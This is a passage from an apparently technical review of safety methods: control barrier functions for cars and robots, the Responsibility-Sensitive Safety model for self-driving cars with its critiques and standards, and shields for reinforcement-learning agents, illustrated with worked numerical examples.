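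Several earlier methods avoided this by requiring *h*′ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. This is far too strict, because by the formula for *h*′, a moving car would have to brake at the full rate *a* even if the wall were a kilometre away.

In 2014, Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada proposed a compromise and applied it to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Their first version used functions that grow to infinity at the edge. The form that later became standard uses *h* itself:

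*h*′(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

Here *u* is the action, and α is an increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero. An action is permitted if it satisfies this inequality. The function *h* is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, the agent can take at least one permitted action.

The inequality limits how fast the agent may use up its margin. If α(*h*) is *h* per second, a car with a margin of 35 m may lose it at up to 35 m/s, and a car with 5 m at only 5 m/s. At least 37% of the margin is left after one second and at least 14% after two, and it never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues trace this special case back to viability theory. A larger α lets the agent approach the edge faster, much as the permissive filter did for Borquez and Fisac's simulated racing car.

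For the car, the inequality works out as

*b* ≥ *a*(1 − *h*/*v*)

The table applies it to a car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s².

| Distance to the wall | Margin *h* | Lowest permitted *h*′ | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Brake at 8 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | −5 m/s | Brake at 6 m/s² or more |
| 45 m | 20 m | −20 m/s | Hold its speed or brake |
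| 60 m | 35 m | −35 m/s | Accelerate at up to 6 m/s², hold its speed or brake |

Suppose the driver wants to hold 20 m/s. The filter starts braking gently 45 m from the wall, builds up to about 6.5 m/s², and then eases off as the car creeps toward the wall. A filter that braked only at the edge of the safe set would do nothing for another 20 m and then apply the full 8 m/s².

### The closest permitted action

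A car approaching a wall has only one control, so the filter just has to raise the braking to the permitted minimum. Most robots have several controls and can correct an unsafe action in many ways. The usual choice is the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. The filter finds it by solving a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

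minimise |*u* − *u*₀|² subject to *h*′(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

where *u*₀ is the proposed action. The method assumes that the system obeys *x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *g*(*x*) now stands for the effect of the controls. Since the action enters this equation linearly, it also enters *h*′ linearly, and the permitted actions are all those on one side of a flat boundary. If *u*₀ is on the permitted side, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it moves *u*₀ straight to the boundary.

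With one constraint and no limits on force, the corrected action is *u*₀ + *sw*/|*w*|², where *s* is the amount by which *h*′ falls short under the proposed action *u*₀, and *w* lists how much each control changes *h*′. If the proposed action for the car at 30 m is to hold its speed, *h*′ is −20 m/s when it should be at least −5, so *s* is 15. Each extra 1 m/s² of braking raises *h*′ by 20/8, so *w* is 2.5 and the corrected braking is 15/2.5, or 6 m/s².

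A computer can solve such problems quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues report that controllers based on quadratic programs had already run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. The filter also needs no grid, because it evaluates *h* and its slope only at the current state.

The same program can include the agent's goal as a second constraint, which the agent may break for a penalty. In one cruise-control simulation, a car with a target speed of 22 m/s started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. The safety constraint required the gap in metres to be at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second. The following car reached 22 m/s while the gap was large enough, then slowed to match the car in front, and never broke the safety constraint.

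### The invariance theorem

The main theorem is that if *h* is a control barrier function, any controller that always chooses permitted actions and does not change them too abruptly keeps the system in the safe set. This holds because *h* is zero at the edge of the set, so α(*h*) is also zero and the inequality becomes *h*′ ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The equation *x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* correctly describes the system, and both *f* and *g* are Lipschitz continuous.
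- The function *h* is smooth enough to have a continuous slope, and the slope is not zero at the edge.
- Every state in the safe set has a permitted action that the agent can take.
- The controller's choice is a Lipschitz continuous function of the state.

None of these assumptions says what the agent is trying to do, so the theorem holds whatever actions the agent proposes to the filter.

A converse also holds if the safe set is bounded and the slope of *h* is not zero at its edge. If any controller of this kind can keep the system in such a set, then *h* is a control barrier function for some α, so the inequality does not rule out the set. Ames, Xu and colleagues give an unbounded set for which the converse fails. The system moves inward everywhere on the edge, but among states with the same small *h*, there is no limit to how fast *h* can fall, so no α works for all of them.

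The theorem does not supply *h*. For the car, *h* equals the value function *V*, so it describes the largest possible safe set. For more complicated systems, engineers often have to use a smaller set. Several researchers have tried to link the two methods. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), for example, cites work from 2021 on "control barrier-value functions".

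### When the model is wrong

The filter calculates *h*′ from a model, so if the model is wrong, the filter permits the wrong actions. For example, a filter built for dry asphalt brakes too late in the rain.

The standard repair is to bound the error and require the inequality to hold in the worst case. Suppose a downhill slope may take up to 1 m/s² off the car's braking. The engineer can then rely on only 7 m/s² and uses that figure in *h*. At 30 m, the margin is 1.4 m instead of 5 m, and the driver has to brake at 7.5 m/s² instead of 6. The car is now safe on any such slope, but the edge of its safe set at 20 m/s has moved from 25 m to 28.6 m.

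Engineers can sometimes avoid this loss by having the system estimate the model's error while it runs. Panja's *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes adaptive barrier functions, which continually update an estimate of the model's unknown parameters. Bansal and colleagues describe a related experiment with a real drone that learned to fly by trial and error. Its safety filter used a crude model of the drone as a single point, and intervened when the drone neared the edge of the safe set or when new observations cast doubt on the model. The drone learned without crashing and retreated when the experimenters exposed it to a strong disturbance.

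Another approach, *input-to-state safety*, allows a disturbance to push the system slightly out of the safe set but limits how far. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies it to vehicles. The approach is only useful if there is some room between the edge of the safe set and real harm.

### When the controls are too weak

A badly chosen *h* can require more force than the machine can produce. In the cruise-control simulation, the first *h* was the gap minus 1.8 times the speed, which doesn't account for how hard the car can brake. Ames, Xu and colleagues wanted braking to stay below a quarter of gravity, or about 2.5 m/s², for comfort. But a car doing 22 m/s that reaches the minimum gap behind a car doing 10 m/s would have to brake at 6.7 m/s² to keep *h* from falling.

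They fixed this by building the braking limit into *h*, which now also subtracts the extra distance the car needs if it may only brake gently. In simulation, the car braked earlier and stayed within both limits. Their lane-keeping controller applies the same idea to sideways motion. The car may drift up to 0.9 m from the centre of its lane and accelerate sideways at up to 0.3 times gravity. Here *h* is the distance left to the 0.9 m boundary minus the sideways speed squared over twice the permitted acceleration, the same form as *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

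Both functions came from working out the best manoeuvre by hand. Ames, Xu and colleagues left open the problem of finding such functions for general classes of systems. The 2019 overview offers two partial answers, calculating *h* from a recovery manoeuvre chosen in advance or having a computer search for a suitable polynomial.

A similar problem arises when the controls do not affect *h*′ at all. If *h* is the distance to the wall, *h*′ is −*v*, and braking changes it only over time. *Higher-order* barrier functions handle this by treating *h*′ + α(*h*) as a new barrier function and applying the inequality to it. Ames and colleagues used a version of this method to place the feet of a simulated two-legged robot on stepping stones.

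However, the method does not account for the brakes' limits. With both α functions set to *h* per second, the car at 30 m and 20 m/s would have to brake at 10 m/s². Its brakes can only reach 8 m/s², although that is enough to stop in time. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) presents "input-constrained" barrier functions for this combination of problems.

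### When constraints conflict

Each constraint cuts off part of the action space, and two together may leave no allowed action. Suppose the constraint for the wall requires the car to brake at 6 m/s² or more, but a truck is following so closely that braking harder than 4 m/s² would cause a rear-end collision. The quadratic program then has no solution, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the filter should do in that case.

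One repair is to let the filter break the less important constraint with a penalty, as the cruise controller does with its target speed. Garg and colleagues describe another, adjusting α while the system runs. If α is 2*h* per second instead of *h*, the wall requires only 4 m/s² of braking at 30 m, and the conflict disappears for now. But the car has only delayed its braking, and the conflict will return unless the truck drops back. The only complete solution is to find a safe set in which the agent can always satisfy all the constraints together, which brings back the problem of computing such a set.

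Safety constraints can also leave the agent stuck short of its goal even when the program has a solution. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. A robot whose goal is directly behind a wide wall may drive up to the wall and stop, because the permitted action closest to driving toward the goal is always to stay put. Garg and colleagues call such filters myopic because they choose the best action for the present instant only, and propose checking predicted future paths as well.

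### When measurements are noisy

The filter requires the state, but sensors only estimate it. If a radar reading of 30 m is 2 m too high, the car's margin is 3 m instead of 5 m, and the driver has to brake at 6.8 m/s² instead of 6. The usual fix is to apply the inequality to the worst state consistent with the measurements.

A similar error arises because the theorem assumes that the controller adjusts its action continuously, while a computer holds each action until its next calculation. The system may break the inequality in between. Engineers correct for this by tightening the inequality by the most that *h*′ could change before the next calculation.

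Barrier functions also have some built-in protection against small errors. If noise pushes the system just outside the safe set, *h* becomes negative and −α(*h*) becomes positive, so the inequality requires *h* to rise. Ames and colleagues stress that the controller then drives the system back towards the safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect for errors in the model.

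This protection only works if the agent has enough control force. The car at 30 m and 25 m/s has a margin of −9 m, and the inequality requires it to brake at 10.9 m/s². Its brakes can provide at most 8 m/s², so it cannot return to the safe set. Full braking only holds *h* at −9 m until the car hits the wall.

The repairs also add up. If the engineer allows for both the slope that may weaken the brakes and the radar error of 2 m, the car needs a measured distance of at least 30.6 m at 20 m/s. The filter would then treat the car at 30 m as outside the safe set, although on a flat road with an accurate radar it could stop with 5 m to spare.

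## Safe distance as a legal duty for self-driving cars, from 2017

A barrier function can protect a car against a disturbance of limited size, such as a downhill slope or a radar error. Other drivers are harder to allow for because the worst they could physically do is so extreme. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it, so a safe set that allowed for every possible swerve would exclude ordinary motorway driving.

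*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a model that turns a legal duty to take care into distances in metres. RSS allows only for what other drivers might reasonably do. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

### Absolute safety and test mileage

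Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car surrounded by others has no such action. Any car that drives on motorways with more than two lanes will eventually be surrounded, so a manufacturer that insisted on absolute safety would have to keep its cars parked.

The usual alternative was to drive test cars a long way and count the accidents. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident per billion hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, which would take a thousand cars driving day and night about 114 years.

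Even a billion hours of test driving would be weak evidence that a car is safe. A car that causes an average of one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of causing none in that time, so testers could easily mistake it for a car that never crashes. Any change to the planning software could also introduce a new fault, so the count would have to start again. A company could also collect easy miles on empty roads.

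The amount of driving needed depends on the safety target. The same thousand cars could drive 30 million miles, or a million hours, in about six weeks. Mileage can therefore help show that one version of the software is roughly as safe as human drivers, but it can't practically support a claim of one death per billion hours.

Simulation doesn't remove the difficulty, because a simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving program may be wrong after the company changes the program. The new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulator's builders had never seen that behaviour, the simulated humans may not react to it as real ones would. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also distrust fixed lists of test scenarios, because developers can tune a car to pass them.

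### The duty of care in five rules

Tort law, the part of civil law that deals with harm people do to each other, imposes a *duty of care*, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, and their answers change with social norms. RSS is one interpretation of this duty, precise enough for a computer to follow.

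The designers wanted their interpretation of the law to agree with how people already understand it and to permit useful driving. In most countries, a car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust their speed would block traffic. Engineers also had to be able to verify that a car obeys the interpretation, which is impossible if a harmless-looking action now could put the car at fault much later.

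The model starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way if others have not given it.
4. Take care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Avoid any accident you can, unless doing so would cause another.

Under these rules, the car must avoid causing accidents and compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, but it no longer has to stay out of every accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the case in which every driver obeys the rules "utopia", because there would then be no accidents.

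### The safe distance

The first rule has the simplest mathematics. Two cars are driving in one lane, and the front one suddenly brakes. In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating at that moment and goes on accelerating until it responds. It then brakes, perhaps less sharply than the car in front. The smallest safe distance between them is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

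or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ that of the front car. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. The rear car will brake at *b*₁ or more, and the front car at *b*₂ or less.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes up to 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 21.5 m during the response time and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs another 66.1 m to stop, for a total of 87.6 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be at least 62.6 m.

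The 87.6 m is a pessimistic version of the stopping zone that Gibson and Crooks described in 1938. RSS subtracts the front car's braking distance of 25 m because a moving car, unlike a wall, travels forward while it brakes.

| Assumptions | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Response in 1 s, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, front car at 8 m/s² or less | 62.6 m |
| Same, but the rear car responds in 0.5 s | 43.2 m |
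| Same as the first row, but the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 40.6 m |
| Same as the first row, but the front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| Same as the first row, but the front car may stop instantly | 87.6 m |

A manufacturer can measure and improve its own car's response time and brakes, but it can't measure the brakes of every car that might be in front. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has allowed for only 8, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, the rear car still needs 5 m to stop when it hits the other car, at about 6 m/s.

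Allowing for an instant stop would remove this risk, but the car would then have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads. The car can therefore use the 25 m between 62.6 and 87.6 m only because people have agreed on what to expect from the driver in front. A comparable calculation for software actions would need similar limits on what other people and programs may do.

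*ScenePilot* (2026), a system that generates dangerous situations for testing self-driving cars, uses a variant of the formula in which both cars react instantly and brake as hard as they physically can. For two identical cars at the same speed, this variant gives a safe distance of zero, so the entire 62.6 m comes from assumptions about the delay, the possible acceleration and the difference in braking. If the rear car held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, 45 m would be enough.

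### Dangerous situations and the proper response

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, with no gap along the road, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. The distance is safe if a small gap would remain after both cars drift toward each other with limited acceleration during the response time and then cancel their sideways motion. The gap is needed because cars always wobble a little in their lanes.

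Two cars are in a *dangerous situation* when they are too close both along the road and sideways. How they must respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car is following another, they are already too close sideways, so the danger begins when the gap along the road gets too short, and the rear car must brake. If they are side by side, the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other, and they must stop the sideways movement.

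The *proper response* of a following car has two stages. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least *b*₁ until the distance is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped. The front car must also not brake harder than *b*₂.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction:

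- Before the rear car sets off, the distance is safe and it has hit nothing.
- Suppose the distance is safe at some later time. A collision can't happen without a dangerous situation first, so if the distance never becomes unsafe, there is no collision.
- If it does become unsafe, consider the first moment at which this happens. The gap is then just large enough for the rear car to respond properly and stop in time, whatever the front car does within its limits.
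- The response therefore ends without a crash, either at a safe distance or with the rear car at rest. The car may not set off again until the distance is safe, which brings it back to the second step.

This is invariance with a recovery action, as with the car and the wall, except that it also depends on what the other driver does. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the result as reducing future safety to a condition the car can check now. A safety filter can use this check as its monitor and the proper response as its fallback.

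The fifth rule applies when another driver fails to respond properly. The car then predicts that the other driver will keep the same acceleration and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the crash. It may swerve or brake, but only if this respects its duties to everyone else. Such a manoeuvre may not exist, and the prediction may be wrong.

### One pair of cars at a time

RSS is applied to each surrounding car separately, and the resulting restrictions are then combined. On a single road, the car's duties to the traffic ahead are all upper limits on its acceleration. If it must brake at 4 m/s² or more for one car and at 2 m/s² or more for another, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of cars, and the proof for two cars extends to all of them.

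This only works because of how RSS divides the duties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a rule that a car must speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. The car might then have to both accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the one in front. To resolve the conflict, it would have to consider all the traffic together, which takes much more computation and a different proof.

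A barrier-function filter can face the same conflict when a car has a wall ahead and a truck close behind. RSS makes the truck driver responsible for keeping a safe gap behind the car, so the car may brake as hard as necessary to avoid the wall. This rule assigns responsibility for a crash with the truck but doesn't prevent one.

At junctions, duties to cars on two different roads can contradict each other, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added separate definitions that give one of the roads priority.

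Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object to treating each pair of cars separately. A car that brakes repeatedly may cause the driver behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. A car that suddenly crosses two lanes may startle a nearby driver into hitting someone else. RSS does not hold the first car responsible in either case. They translated several of the rules into a logic of obligations, in which choosing not to refrain from something is the same as doing it, and concluded that RSS permits a car to facilitate accidents between others.

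The objection is strongest in traffic with human drivers. If the second and third cars both kept their RSS distances, repeated braking within the agreed limit would not make them collide. But the third driver may well be following too closely, and an attentive human in the first car might notice and brake more smoothly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also left out the fourth and fifth rules, which they considered too vague to formalise. The fifth requires a car to avoid accidents where it can, but the 2017 paper defines this rule to cover only accidents involving the car itself.

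### Proofs in KeYmaera X

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of the model with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems in which a computer makes decisions while something moves continuously. They proved that two cars driving in the same direction never collide if they start at a safe distance and follow the rules. The central step was to find a condition that remains true throughout, which is that if the rear car braked at *b*₁ and the front car at *b*₂, the rear car would not stop beyond the point where the front car would stop.

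They proved the same for two cars driving toward each other in one lane, where both have to brake. They also showed that the distances are the smallest possible under the formula's assumptions. If the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour within the rules ends in a collision. Shortening the distance therefore requires changing the assumptions, for example by building a car that responds faster.

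Strauss and Mitsch then translated simple controllers from the model into Python code. The translation preserves the proof, apart from rounding errors. They also derived a monitor that raises an alarm when a car's behaviour departs from the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long, and the monitor raised the alarm early enough that the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

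They left verifying the sideways rules for later work. A car can drift left and then right without stopping in between, so their proofs don't easily extend to those rules. They also assumed that a car can brake at the stated rate, without modelling the grip of its tyres.

### Ice, hills and uncertain measurements

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what happens when the figures in the formula are wrong. Intel, where Weast worked, paid for the research, so the criticism did not come from a competitor.

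Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s comes up behind a truck at 20 m/s. The car responds in half a second, without accelerating, and brakes at 8 m/s², while the truck can only manage 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of about 21 m, because from there the car's stopping point is behind the truck's. But the car closes 23.5 m on the truck before their speeds match, so it would hit the truck before either stopped. Koopman and colleagues added an equation for such cases. The published safety proofs avoid them by assuming that the front car's maximum braking is higher than the rear car's minimum. A designer who adjusts the figures to suit the vehicle ahead can't rely on that assumption.

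The figures for the front car are hard to know. Its owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes, and a boulder falling in its path could stop it faster than any brakes could. The rear car may brake less well than expected because its brakes are hot or wet, or because its tyres are using some of their grip to take a bend. Even on the same snowy road, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind has its wheels on ice.

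Koopman and colleagues calculated how much this matters at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and acceleration of up to 0.3 *g*. One *g* is 9.8 m/s², about as hard as most cars can brake.

| Braking the rear car can count on | Front car brakes at up to 0.3 g | Front car brakes at up to 1 g | No limit on the front car's braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g, on ice | 621 m | 695 m | 727 m |
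| 0.3 g | 26 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6 g | 2 m | 41 m | 72 m |

A car that always kept the largest of these distances would be useless on a warm summer day. Even that distance might not prevent a collision. Koopman and colleagues describe two cars crossing an icy valley, in which the first slides down one side and up the other, then slides back down and hits the second.

Their remedy is to divide the operating domain into many small ones, each with narrow limits on grip, slope and other factors that affect braking. Engineers work out the worst case in each domain, prove that the distance is sufficient there, and can also test it on a real road. The car switches domains as conditions change. It might slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it hasn't detected any ice, or when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. If conditions fall outside every defined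 domain, the car adopts a defensive mode and usually stops.

The proof then holds within each small domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified its domain correctly. This division helps because engineers can concentrate on estimating the conditions and the car can keep shorter distances when they are good, though Koopman and colleagues admit that it may look like shuffling the uncertainty around. A car that misidentifies ice as dry road may still keep 41 m when it needs 695 m. They left the mathematics of deciding when to switch for later work.

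Sensors add another uncertainty. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car can't be sure of obeying the first rule if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues planned for this by having at least two independent systems detect each object. If the systems fail independently, they will rarely fail together, and engineers can test each one with far less data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support the target of one death per billion hours. The reduction in data is much smaller if the same fog or glare makes both systems fail.

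Koopman and colleagues also warn that a run of bad readings is always possible. A car could average more readings to make this less likely, but it may have to brake before it has collected enough.

### Calibration against human drivers

Someone still has to choose the values, and one way is to fit them to *naturalistic driving data*, which researchers record from people on ordinary trips. Hasuo cites an example from a 2020 calibration study by Xu, Wang and Wu, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. At 20 m/s, these values give a distance of 34 m, little more than half of the 62.6 m in the earlier example. The common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front gives 40 m.

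Most of the reduction comes from the shorter response time, which a computer may achieve but few people can. A person who takes one second to react, doesn't accelerate during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 45 m. At 34 m, that person can stop in time only if they brake harder than 4 m/s² or the driver in front brakes more gently than 8 m/s².

Recorded driving can show what other road users are used to, and so whether a self-driving car will seem timid or aggressive to them. It is weaker evidence of what is safe, because most recordings of people following too closely show no crash. Emergency braking is also rare, so the recordings contain few examples of the front car's hardest braking, which is the value that matters most for the proof.

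The rear car's 4 m/s² may include some margin, because Hasuo interprets this value as the hardest comfortable braking rather than the car's maximum. A car capable of braking at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt could lose half of that in the rain and still meet its duty. If engineers instead set *b*₁ to the car's maximum braking in good conditions, the required distance is shorter, but the car has less protection on a wet road.

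### From company model to standard

Mobileye hoped the industry would adopt RSS as a common definition of safe driving. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* describes a project to write a technical standard at IEEE, the engineers' association. The project, P2846, started under the title "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making", with Weast as chair.

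By mid-2020, the title no longer fitted the group's task, which according to IEEE (2020) was to describe the minimum set of reasonable assumptions that any safety model should use, with ways to check conformance and one example model. By then the group had elected a vice chair from Waymo, which runs its own self-driving cars. When IEEE (2022) announced the finished standard, Weast had stepped down and Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair.

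For a set of traffic scenarios, IEEE 2846-2022 lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that developers must take into account. Its binding part does not prescribe the RSS formula. Non-binding annexes give examples of how to use these assumptions about behaviour, and an accompanying white paper applies them to several safety models. IEEE's working group says that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

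Companies with competing software could agree more easily on what to expect of other drivers than on one company's rules for responding to them. IEEE 2846 keeps the part of RSS that the margin depends on most, but only as a framework. Developers therefore still have to justify their own figure for how hard the front car may brake, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to set it. IEEE 3321-2024 gives guidance on choosing and validating values for such assumptions. An amendment to IEEE 2846, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user.

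Researchers still use the RSS formula itself. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses it to space small aircraft flying one behind another over cities. According to that paper, the rule formally assures safety but guarantees nothing about traffic flow, which was also a concern on motorways.

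### Certificates and theorems

In March 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's *safety management system* for Level 4 cars, which drive without human supervision within a defined operating domain. Mobileye (2026) wrote in the headline of its announcement that TÜV SÜD had certified its "AV Safety Approach". The auditors had spent a year reviewing the company's processes, policies and division of safety responsibilities, and found that they met a European Union regulation on automated driving. The announcement does not mention the RSS formula.

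A second decision, in October 2026, concerned automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver of a frontal collision and brakes if necessary. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Mobileye's development process complies with ISO 21448 (Gasgoo, *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate*, 2026). This standard deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't recognise an object in poor light. The standard addresses some of the weaknesses that Koopman and colleagues identified, but the certificate again covers how the company works, not how often the system will prevent a crash.

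The RSS theorems show that two cars will not collide if both follow the rules, the measurements are right and the brakes perform as assumed. They apply to any company's car that meets these conditions, but no theorem shows that Mobileye's cars do. The audits make it more likely that Mobileye's engineers have looked for ways the conditions could fail.

Mobileye plans to start its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). The audits and proofs cannot show how often its cars will misjudge a distance or meet a driver who brakes harder than the formula allows. To estimate this, the company will also need driving records, including the mileage that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered insufficient on its own.

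## Shields and side-effect measures for learning agents, 2017 to 2022

Safe following distances and barrier functions rely on physical quantities, such as distance and speed, that change smoothly. Many software agents instead choose from a short list of actions, and there may be no distance between a safe state and a harmful one. From 2017, researchers applied the idea of a safe set to such agents.

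Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. It gradually learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible.

### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a safety filter for discrete actions, called a *shield*. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and must learn to do this with as little energy as possible. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

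An engineer writes these rules in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Half of the rule about wear is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Here G means "always" and X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A computer turns the rules into an *automaton*, a small machine whose state records the relevant part of the past, such as how long ago the valve last moved, so a rule about history becomes a rule about the present state.

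The engineer also supplies an abstract model of the world, which has to cover only what matters for safety. For the tank, it contains the water level and the possible flows. It leaves out how much energy the heater uses, which the agent has to learn.

The computer combines the automaton and the model into a two-player game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each round, the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the model, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it breaks a rule. To solve the game, the computer removes every state that breaks a rule, then keeps removing states from which the environment can force the agent into a removed state until there are none left to remove. The remaining states are the safe set, and the shield blocks every action that might lead out of it.

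The tank's shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99, the highest safe level in the model. Similarly, the agent can't close the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Without the rule about wear, the agent could safely open the valve at up to 97 litres. Solving the game automatically accounts for how the rules interact, so the engineer doesn't have to work this out.

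A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe action afterwards. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but the agent may never learn that its own choice was unsafe, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The computer built the tank's shield in less than a second. In simulation, agents found the best policy much sooner with the shield than without it. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent playing the submarine game *Seaquest*. One rule forbade the submarine to surface without any rescued divers while it had enough oxygen. Closeness to breaking this rule can't be measured as a physical distance, but the shield enforced it in the same way and didn't lower the agent's scores.

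The guarantee depends on the model being correct. If 3 litres per second flow into the real tank, the model is wrong, and this counts as a win for the agent in the game. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some model is necessary when the safety of an action depends on the state.

Recent work tries to make shields less rigid. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that detects when the environment violates the model's assumptions and rewrites its specification, weakening the agent's goals only when necessary. In *Seaquest* and a simulated mine pump, agents with this shield earned near-optimal rewards and obeyed every rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds both kinds of shield from a model, and warns that replacing actions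 can bias what the agent learns.

*SiLR* (2026) and *MENTOR* (2026) apply shielding to language-model agents that call tools. *SiLR* simulates each proposed call one step ahead, which avoids solving a game. But one step can be too short. A one-step check on the tank would let the valve open at 95 litres, because the level could be at most 97 a second later.

### Limits on average cost

The cost budgets that Wachi and colleagues describe belong to an older framework, the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a model that gives the probability of each next state for every action in every state. With a reward *r*, a cost *c* and a budget *B*, the agent has to

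maximise the expected total of *r*, subject to the expected total of *c* ≤ *B*

A limit on average cost allows some actions that a shield blocks. Suppose the flows into and out of the tank vary independently from second to second, with every value in their ranges equally likely. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the level exceeds 99 within three seconds about once in 720 openings. A shield blocks the opening because the level could exceed 99, but a constrained agent may open the valve if its limit allows one such failure per 500 openings.

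If the worst outcome is a wet floor, the average is probably the more sensible standard, since a shield gives up useful actions to prevent rare and minor harm. The average makes less sense if a single failure could kill someone. The shield also needs only the range of possible flows, while the constrained agent has to learn how likely each flow is. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) combines the two approaches by using shields that guarantee a probability of safety.

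### Collisions in the geometry of a gridworld

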